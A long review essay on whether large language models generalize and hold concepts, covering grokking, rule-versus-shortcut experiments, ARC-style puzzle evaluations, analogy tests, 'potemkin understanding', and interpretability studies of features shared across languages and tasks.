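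Written steps therefore help only if the model gets them right and uses them. Qwen3-32B got 26% of sums of 35-digit numbers right when it answered at once, 14% when it planned and calculated in its own way, and 39% with the supplied procedure. These results may have little bearing on reasoning models, which are trained extensively to produce steps that lead to correct answers.

Tools change the task more. A model can add numbers with hundreds of digits by writing a one-line Python program, as long as it copies the numbers correctly, because Python does the addition. Barman and colleagues accept that tools could extend the range of correct answers, but they think this supports their view, since a tool adds structure that examples alone don't provide. We teach children to add long numbers with pencil and paper, though, and we count that as knowing how to add. A network's ability to add unaided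 is different from its ability to recognise when addition is needed and get it done.

### From memorising to an algorithm

During training, a small network can change from memorising examples to using a general method. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of operations such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The networks were given part of each table and had to fill in the rest.

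In the best-known run, which used modular division, the network fitted nearly all its training examples within a thousand steps but failed on examples it hadn't been trained on. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all of the unseen examples right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training after ten thousand steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

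Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a transformer with one layer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network worked with sines and cosines of the angles, combining them with identities such as:

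cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Removing the parts of the network's activity that corresponded to these rotations ruined its answers.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The rotation mechanism developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only as the network discarded them. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the general method because it could fit the examples with smaller weights than memorisation needed.

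Modular addition is easier to check than ordinary addition because its table is finite. Researchers can test all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, which leaves no untested pair where the network's answers could differ from the rule, as quus differs from addition. The finite table also limits what the result shows, because the network never has to handle a number larger than 112.

### Words that swap roles

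In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated what makes a network learn a rule instead of a shortcut. They trained networks from scratch on two patterns, ABA and ABB. Each prompt gave one complete example of a pattern and the first two items of a second example. The prompts used arbitrary tokens, but the task is easier to see with words. "Dog cup dog pen hat" follows ABA, so the next word should be "pen", while "dog cup cup pen hat" follows ABB, so the next word should be "hat".

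Normally any token could play either role, but in some versions Li and Webb gave part of the vocabulary fixed roles during training. Suppose "dog" and "pen" appear only as A, and "cup" and "hat" only as B. A network can then copy the fourth word whenever the third is an A-word, and the fifth whenever the third is a B-word. This shortcut always works in training and never requires comparing the third word with the first two.

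Li and Webb swapped the words' roles at test time. "Cup dog cup hat pen" still follows ABA, so the correct answer is "hat". But the third word is now a B-word, so the shortcut gives "pen". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, trained with every token in a fixed role, were near perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but failed the reversed test. Networks with larger vocabularies did well on the reversed test even when trained with fixed roles. With thousands of tokens, a network has many more roles to memorise, but the rule for comparing the third word with the first stays the same.

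Li and Webb also tested whether a network had an internal representation of the rule that didn't depend on the particular tokens. They averaged the network's activity at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Then, on a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at the third token and added the ABB average. If the network relies on such a representation, it should now answer as if the prompt followed ABB. Their flip rate is the share of prompts on which it did.

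More varied training generally produced higher flip rates:

- With 200 different training prompts, the flip rate was near zero, and the networks also failed on new prompts. With 100,000 or more, it was 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it was 0%. It was 5% with 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more.
- With 100 tokens and ten rules instead of two, it was 95% instead of 5%. The ten rules were longer patterns, such as ABCBA.
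- As the share of tokens with fixed roles rose from none to all, it fell from 98% to near zero, although accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt stayed near its maximum.

Li and Webb interpret a low flip rate as a sign that a network has learned a statistical solution instead of a symbolic one. This interpretation is convincing when tokens have fixed roles. But the networks with 100 tokens and no fixed roles also answered new prompts correctly, although the tokens themselves gave no clue to the rule. These networks must have compared the tokens, perhaps with a separate mechanism for each one. A low flip rate therefore shows that a network lacks one shared representation of the rule, but the network may still behave as the rule requires.

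When Li and Webb trained networks with small vocabularies well past the point where they answered correctly, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, much as in grokking. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, their standard 12-layer network had a flip rate of zero when it reached high accuracy, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it had too little capacity for the statistical solution.

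Li and Webb tested whether these results depend on attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare tokens with one another, by training plain multilayer networks without it. These networks receive the whole prompt as one long list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, their flip rate was 100% in all five runs. They needed about twice as many training steps as the transformers, but vocabulary size and fixed roles affected them in a similar way.

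In this task, even a plain network learned something that behaves like a symbolic rule when its training data was varied enough. The network must still have some inductive bias, as every learner does, but evidently not one designed for comparing tokens. The result matters because critics such as Gary Marcus have long argued that abstract thought needs symbolic machinery and that ordinary neural networks lack it.

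The same thing happened in a second task, where a network is given a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". But both tasks are very simple, and apart from the version with ten rules, their prompts are only five tokens long. The transformers also reproduced only some of the symbolic mechanisms that researchers have found in pretrained LLMs.

### Where a rule and its rivals disagree

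The reversed test works because the rule and the shortcut give different answers to "cup dog cup hat pen". To design such a test, researchers think of simpler rules that fit the training data, then find inputs for which those rules and the intended one give different answers. The same approach can reveal unintended rules in other tasks, including grid puzzles.

A single test can rule out some rival explanations but not others. Suppose a network copies whichever of the last two words belongs to the same group as the third. For "cup dog cup hat pen", it answers "hat", because "cup" and "hat" are both B-words. It passes the reversed test without comparing the third word with the first two. A prompt whose words all come from one group would expose this shortcut, because both of the last two words would be in the third word's group. Training on words without fixed roles would make the shortcut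 harder to learn, because it would fail on some of the training prompts.

No finite set of tests rules out every rival to addition, because one can always define another quus that differs from addition just beyond the largest sum tested. But nothing in a typical training set or network design would lead a network to learn a function that gives 5 when a number reaches 57. A rule that fails on numbers longer than any in training is a much more serious rival, because networks have repeatedly learned rules like that.

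## Applying a concept in different settings

Li and Webb's networks could apply the pattern ABA to new words, but only in prompts of one fixed form. Someone who understands the idea of something returning after an interruption can also recognise it in a rhyme scheme or a piece of music, an ability called cross-domain application. To test LLMs for this ability, researchers need a view of what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about that.

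### Sorting, inferring and recombining

On one account, people have the concept of being inside something if they can sort cases correctly, for example by saying whether a coin is inside a purse or a dot is inside a ring. By that standard, an LLM has the concept if it sorts new cases about as well as people do, whatever method it uses.

On another account, having a concept requires being able to draw inferences with it. If the coin is inside the purse and the purse is inside the car, then the coin is inside the car and will go wherever the car goes. A model that sorts pictures perfectly but can't draw such conclusions lacks the concept "inside" on this account. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) defends a related view, that concepts resemble theories. It argues that language statistics alone are not enough for understanding, although computers could in principle achieve it.

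The philosopher Gareth Evans set a stricter condition in 1982, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a concept of. So a person who can think that the purse is red and that the coin is inside the car can also think that the coin is red. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar observation, which they called systematicity. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that a mind that builds its thoughts from reusable symbols must have this property, whereas a neural network could represent one of these thoughts but not the other.

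On these views, an LLM that has the concept of being inside should be able to combine it with any other concept it has, even in odd cases like a car inside a purse. Succeeding with only some combinations would be evidence that it lacks the concept. But Evans's condition is about which thoughts someone can have, and a person can understand a thought and still make mistakes in a puzzle about it, so a few errors wouldn't prove that the LLM lacks the concept.

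In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test of recombination using commands for an imaginary robot. Networks learned to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, but they saw "jump" only by itself during training. On new commands such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1% right.

Those networks were much smaller than LLMs and of an older type, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, researchers at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to break commands into simpler ones, and it got at least 99% of SCAN's test commands right. A year later, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many versions of the task, changing the meanings of the words between versions, and it solved nearly all the "jump" commands. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that these networks needed special help to become systematic,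 while people always are. That may be a good argument about human minds, but we can't use it to judge how systematic a given LLM is.

### Whether words must refer to things

Some critics also require a concept to be connected to the things it is about. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues for this with a thought experiment. Two communities live in such different worlds that they share no concepts. By coincidence, their languages have the same words, and the probability of each word following a given context is the same in both. A model trained on text from one community could not determine which world the words refer to, so Nissani concludes that its words are "totally detached from their concepts".

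The argument depends heavily on the coincidence that a completely different world could produce the same word statistics as ours. Nissani defends this with the principle that whatever exists is possible, but the existence of our statistics doesn't show that another world could produce them. For example, it is hard to see how a community without the concept of number could fill its books with correct sums. Even if the coincidence did occur, the model would still have learned how the words relate to one another, which is much of what the inferential account requires.

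Text seems to contain a lot of information about those relations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of everyday objects and asked for the word each one described. It was right 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. They also used distances between the model's internal representations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Although the people had judged from images, the predictions matched their choices 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 43.5% for an older method of representing words.

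A model's words might also refer to things the way many of ours do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Whether an LLM belongs to such a community in the relevant sense is debatable. But a model could sort, infer and recombine correctly even if its words referred to nothing, so whether they refer to anything makes little difference to the interpretation of the experiments below.

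### Right answers from unintended rules

Many experiments on concepts use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Leading models now solve most of the original puzzles, but a correct grid does not show which rule the model used.

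In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rules as well. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

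The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the numbers that occurred least often, took the second smallest, and got the right answer by coincidence.

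In a subtler case, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the shapes on top hide much of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all of that task's test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible and solid.

These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

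| Model | Correct answers (text) | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers (images) | Intended rule stated (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the answers right, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. On text, o3 scored slightly higher without Python, at 77.1%, but its correct answers were less often based on the intended rule.

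The human data is incomplete. The original study recorded people's rules only when their answers were correct, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. It is very unlikely that all of them were, but the true difference could be somewhat smaller than it appears.

A more serious problem is that people saw pictures while the models received digits. Digits contain patterns that pictures do not, such as one colour having a higher number than another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if given digits, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction. The problem doesn't undermine their case against that claim, but it does mean the comparison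 can't show that models are more inclined to take shortcuts than people given the same input.

With images, the models' scores apparently understated their ability, as in Millière and Rathkopf's example of the anxious student. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and about half of o3's responses contained some visual error.

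A stated rule might not describe how the model really found its answer, but it is still useful evidence, because the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases. But when Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. So on many tasks, a model may find the intended concept on one attempt and miss it on the next.

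### New tasks for old concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 newly generated tasks for the same 16 concepts. Each task combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers inside and around it, and the rule might be to turn the markers inside it green. If the rule instead selects the objects above something, the task is about "above and below".

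Each task has three worked examples and ten test grids. The best of the eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

Those two figures fall between two extremes. If the model had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, both would be about 63%. If it had instead had a 63% chance on every grid, whatever the task, it would have solved at least one grid in practically every task and all ten in about 1%. In many tasks the model evidently had a method that worked on only some grids, or applied the right rule unreliably. Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain much of this, because the researchers checked every task by hand.

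Some concepts were much harder than others. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of grids right for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but 36% for "same and different" and 33% for counting. The counting score may be low partly because the new tasks show the count as coloured stripes laid over the grid.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples. They measured how often the activity for one task was closer to that for another task with the same label than to that for a task with a different label. Chance is 50%. In the layer where actions stood out most, the figure was 73% for actions, 65% for the intended concepts, 63% for layouts and 58% for ways of selecting objects. Tasks that move objects, for instance, tended to be close together even when they belonged to different concepts. The figure for actions was still 72% when the researchers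 compared only tasks that looked similar.

So the model grouped tasks more by the action required than by the concept the designers had in mind. It may still have had the designers' concepts, since it could represent "inside" at some other point in the text. Moving an object is also a general idea that applies to many scenes, and half of the 16 concepts are themselves kinds of action, such as copying or counting. But the evidence is correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues say, and showing that the model relies on these groupings to solve the tasks would require a causal intervention.

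### Scrambled alphabets

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become?" Most people say "i j k m". GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

The ordinary alphabet is extremely common in training data, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. The prompt contained the new alphabet, so solvers didn't have to memorise it. On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 got 49%, GPT-4 got 45% and GPT-3.5 got 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much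 worse with the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest problems, people and models both did poorly with any alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast in puzzles where the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. Moving the missing entry from its usual place at the bottom right reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. But GPT-4 did as well with symbols as with digits, so it could apply these patterns to one kind of new material.

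In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell and to Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), both of which tested GPT-3 on altered letter problems. Webb and colleagues argued that solving these problems requires counting to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that LLMs are known to count badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find the positions. They also reported that 46% of its mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

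This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate counting. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only the answer. With code, it usually wrote out its reasoning, and the written reasoning may have helped as much as the code did. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next letter in the altered alphabets, and a problem that replaces "d" with the next letter requires little more than that. Counting also doesn't obviously explain the trouble with the moved blank.

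Later results suggest that the failures were a limit of those models, not of LLMs in general. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled alphabet from the reply. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems that required moving one place in the alphabet and 97% of those that required moving two. GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%, while people in the earlier study had solved 51.5% of the two-place problems. All the problems use one previously published scrambled alphabet, so contamination is possible. But Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the two-place problems that required correcting a faulty sequence, so having the problems online evidently did not help every model much.

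### Defining a concept and using it

Letter puzzles test whether a model can apply a rule it has to find for itself, but a model can also fail to apply a concept it explains correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, fake settlements supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

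Their argument begins with exams, which ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. A few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

An interpretation of a concept is a function that classifies each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. Let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but not everywhere. An exam that tests people's understanding well may therefore not work for models, unless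 models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Kripke's example of quus has the same structure, except that the sceptic could invent any rival to addition, while here only the mistakes that people or models can really make matter.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also got about 28% of classifications wrong. The paper reports this rate as 55% because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing would score 100%.

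A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the rates, but it halves all three when the researchers had doubled only the one for classification. Its more important objection is that the study had no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly, because people probably wouldn't make so many mistakes.

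Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried crediting a model with a concept only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept, and models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further questions. But this result doesn't show how people would do. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) offers some evidence from a different task, in which people stated a threshold for applying a colour word and then judged partly recoloured pictures. Their judgements were sometimes only about 30% consistent with the threshold they had stated, but stayed more than 80% consistent with the threshold the judgements implied. People seem to have followed a stable rule while misjudging the amount of colour, so a mismatch between a stated rule and its use doesn't always mean that someone lacks the concept.

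Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2% of the time. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were inconsistent about 33% of the time in this test, so how coherent a model appears depends greatly on the test used.

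*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and the original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the 400 puzzles in the standard way. They passed all five other tests on 47%, 58% and 38% of them respectively. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%. The paper did not formally study how people would do.

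Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. A failure might mean that it didn't find the rule that time, not that it couldn't use the rule in a different way. One of the study's experiments retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each test once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single test five times. This suggests that most of the failures would have appeared even if the model had used the rule in the same way each time.

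Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on other tests agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of potemkin-like failure, but the low figure is almost inevitable, because a wrong answer can't agree with a program that is correct in every case. It is more informative that 21% of the wrong answers did agree. This suggests that some of the programs passed the puzzle's examples but contained a slightly wrong rule, which the model then followed consistently.

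### Concepts that people do not share

Researchers often count it as a failure when a model uses a rule that people wouldn't use. In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, researchers describe asking leading models to judge the reliability of news headlines. The models sometimes reached the same conclusions as people, but justified them with patterns in language. The article concludes that LLMs can match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

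A concept can differ from ours and still be a concept. People once counted whales as fish. Their concept of fish differed from the modern one, and it failed when someone inferred that whales have gills. But sailors could still use it to recognise new cases, infer that a whale lives in the sea, and form combinations such as "a fish bigger than the ship".

Claude's rule for the pile of shapes is similar. Filling little of the surrounding rectangle is a usable concept that applies to any shape on any grid, but it is different from being underneath. It doesn't support the inference that lifting the bottom shape would move the ones on top, and it picks out the wrong shape in some piles. Rules about colour numbers are much narrower, because they can stop working if the colours are numbered differently. Finding a letter's position with code is also unlike what people do, but it works for any alphabet.

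A model generalises to the extent that it can apply a concept across different settings, whether or not the concept resembles a human one. The resemblance does affect how much we can infer from a test. A teacher can infer a lot from a few exam answers because they know how students usually go wrong. A model's concepts may differ from ours, so the same few answers justify a much weaker conclusion, and anyone who wants to rely on the model has to test it in the settings where they plan to use it.

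## Whether models reuse the same internal representations across domains

Suppose a model correctly gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It may have one concept of oppositeness that it applies in all three languages, or three separate lists of word pairs. Its answers alone can't show which, because any given behaviour is compatible with infinitely many internal mechanisms, as de Varda, Pandey and colleagues point out in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026).

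The two possibilities differ inside the network. If the model has one concept, the same internal representation should be active in all three languages, and changing it should change the answers in all three. If it has separate lists, changing the English list should not affect the French answers.

### Finding a feature and testing it

Lindsey and colleagues looked for shared concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the same method that had shown them it plans some of its rhymes. Neurons, the small units that do much of the computation in each layer, are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' combined output from a dictionary of 30 million features. The training penalises both inaccurate reproduction and having many features active at once (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit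 Tracing*). Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers named the features by reading texts in which they were active.

The researchers then traced how the features affected one another for a given prompt. They calculated one feature's contribution to another by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection between them, then discarded the weak contributions and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". The model seemed to use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

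This graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

### The opposite of "small"

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and oppositeness led to features for largeness in each case. Other features tracked the prompt's language and helped produce a word for largeness in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared part, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three graphs.

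The researchers then swapped each part separately:

- They replaced the features for oppositeness with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced smallness with heat, again using features from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that tracked the language. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

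These results are hard to explain if Haiku has three separate lists, because an English list of synonyms would not produce a Chinese synonym. But the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal, so the experiment shows that they can control the answer but doesn't show that they do so alone. English also has a special status, since the features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

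In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, along with their translations, and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while the two versions shared many more in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

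### Adding 6 and 9

Translating a text changes its form but not its subject, so it tests only part of whether models reuse representations across domains. Lindsey and colleagues' findings about addition cover changes in both form and subject.

When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer while others work out its last digit. One feature is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, although the features suggest it used a different method.

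The same feature was active in documents that contained no sums:

- In a table of astronomical observations, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One started at minute 6, so it should end around minute 45.
- In a table of costs, the last figure was $26,880 and the costs were rising by about $9,000 a row, so the next should be about $35,000 to $36,000.
- In an academic citation, the volume number of the journal *Polymer* was 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995.

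When the researchers replaced this feature in the citation with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is evidence that the model predicts the year using a mechanism it also uses for ordinary arithmetic, rather than one that works only for journals.

This is some of the best evidence that an LLM applies one piece of knowledge across domains. However, Lindsey and colleagues don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it chooses which numbers to add, and those abilities are much of what we would call understanding addition.

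### What the method leaves out

The graphs show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why it moves that information. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on option B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graphs for the opposites task have the same gap, because the step from smallness to largeness happens partly through attention.

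In a small test model, the substitute network with the largest dictionary reproduced the model's most likely next token in only about half of the cases tested. The researchers add the missing activity back for each prompt, but they can't interpret it. Even when the outputs match, the substitute may work differently from the original, and the effects of an intervention on the two diverge more with each layer. The graphs also leave out features whose suppression matters, and they remain complicated after pruning.

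Lindsey and colleagues consider the sharing they found a lower bound, because the method can split one concept into several features. But sharing could also be overestimated. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are typically much too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active, so a feature labelled "largeness" may represent something narrower. The swaps are more convincing evidence than the labels because they changed what Haiku wrote.

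### Shared grammar and translation

Other researchers have found shared representations without relying on a dictionary of features. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They trained an intervention that finds a single direction, a, in the model's internal activity that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If b is the activity for the first sentence and s the activity for the second, the intervention changes b to:

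b + ((s − b) · a) a

This moves b to the plural value along the direction a and changes nothing else. If the direction captures grammatical number, the model should now give "are" a higher probability than "is".

The study then applied directions learned in one language to others, covering three grammatical constructions, fifteen languages and four models with at most 3.4 billion weights. These interventions transferred much better across languages than to unrelated constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, so the models seem to reuse these mechanisms across languages to different degrees rather than having one universal grammar.

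Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that LLMs translate by turning a sentence into a representation that belongs to no particular language, then writing the translation from it. If so, the quality of a translation should depend on how well the model handles each language, and not on the particular pair. They predicted quality with the formula:

quality = β₀ + β₁ × (ability in source language) + β₂ × (ability in target language)

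Llama 3.1 8B's abilities in the source and target languages, measured by a knowledge test in 18 languages, explained 73.9% of the variation in its translation quality. Adding the product of the two abilities raised the figure only to 74.1%. The product would miss some effects of particular pairs, such as an advantage in translating between Spanish and Portuguese. However, a statistical model that used only an average score for each source and target language explained 93% of the variation, so such effects could account for at most 7%.

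These figures don't prove that a shared representation exists. A model with a separate mechanism for each language pair could show the same pattern if each mechanism improved with the amount of text in the two languages. Brinton and colleagues also found more direct evidence of sharing, since many of the components that affect translation also affect tasks in a single language.

A feature that is active in many languages may still have little effect on how well a model performs a task. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that prompt Gemma 2 2B to begin translating. They found 22 that were regularly active in four settings with different combinations of source, target and instruction language. They then doubled or removed each one and measured translation quality. Only one feature consistently improved translations when doubled and worsened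 them when removed, and it did so in all 23 settings they tried, including some with no English.

Gemma 3 4B again had 22 recurring features, one of which had a much more consistent effect than the rest. Six others also helped when doubled and hurt when removed in all four original settings, but their effects were weaker. A small effect doesn't prove that a feature is unused, but this result is a reason to trust the swaps in Haiku more than the count of features shared between translations.

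### Variables in a pattern of words

A model can also reuse a representation across unrelated words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B completes ABA and ABB patterns. The model got 95% of them right after two examples.

Take the prompt "dog cup dog, pen hat pen, key sun", which follows ABA, so the next word should be "key". Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones:

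1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it. The second "dog" matches the first word, so the heads pass on that word's position in the example. The result works like a variable, A, that could stand for any word.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the variables from the completed examples. The third word was A both times, so they predict that A comes next.
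3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example and copy it: "key".

To test this account, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word played different roles. "Dog" is the third word of both "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog", but it is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the activity of the first two groups of heads from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, the model's output shifted towards the ABB answer, here "sun". Removing the most important heads from any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

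The variables are only approximately abstract, because they still carry some information about the particular words. But the words were chosen at random, so the mechanism is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only recombine familiar text. Li and Webb also found symbol abstraction heads in networks they trained from scratch.

### Sharing across formats and subjects

A representation that doesn't depend on particular words can still depend on the format of a question. Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are patterns of activity that represent a task shown by examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as "opposite of", in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. For the same relation, the vectors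 from open-ended and multiple-choice questions had almost nothing in common.

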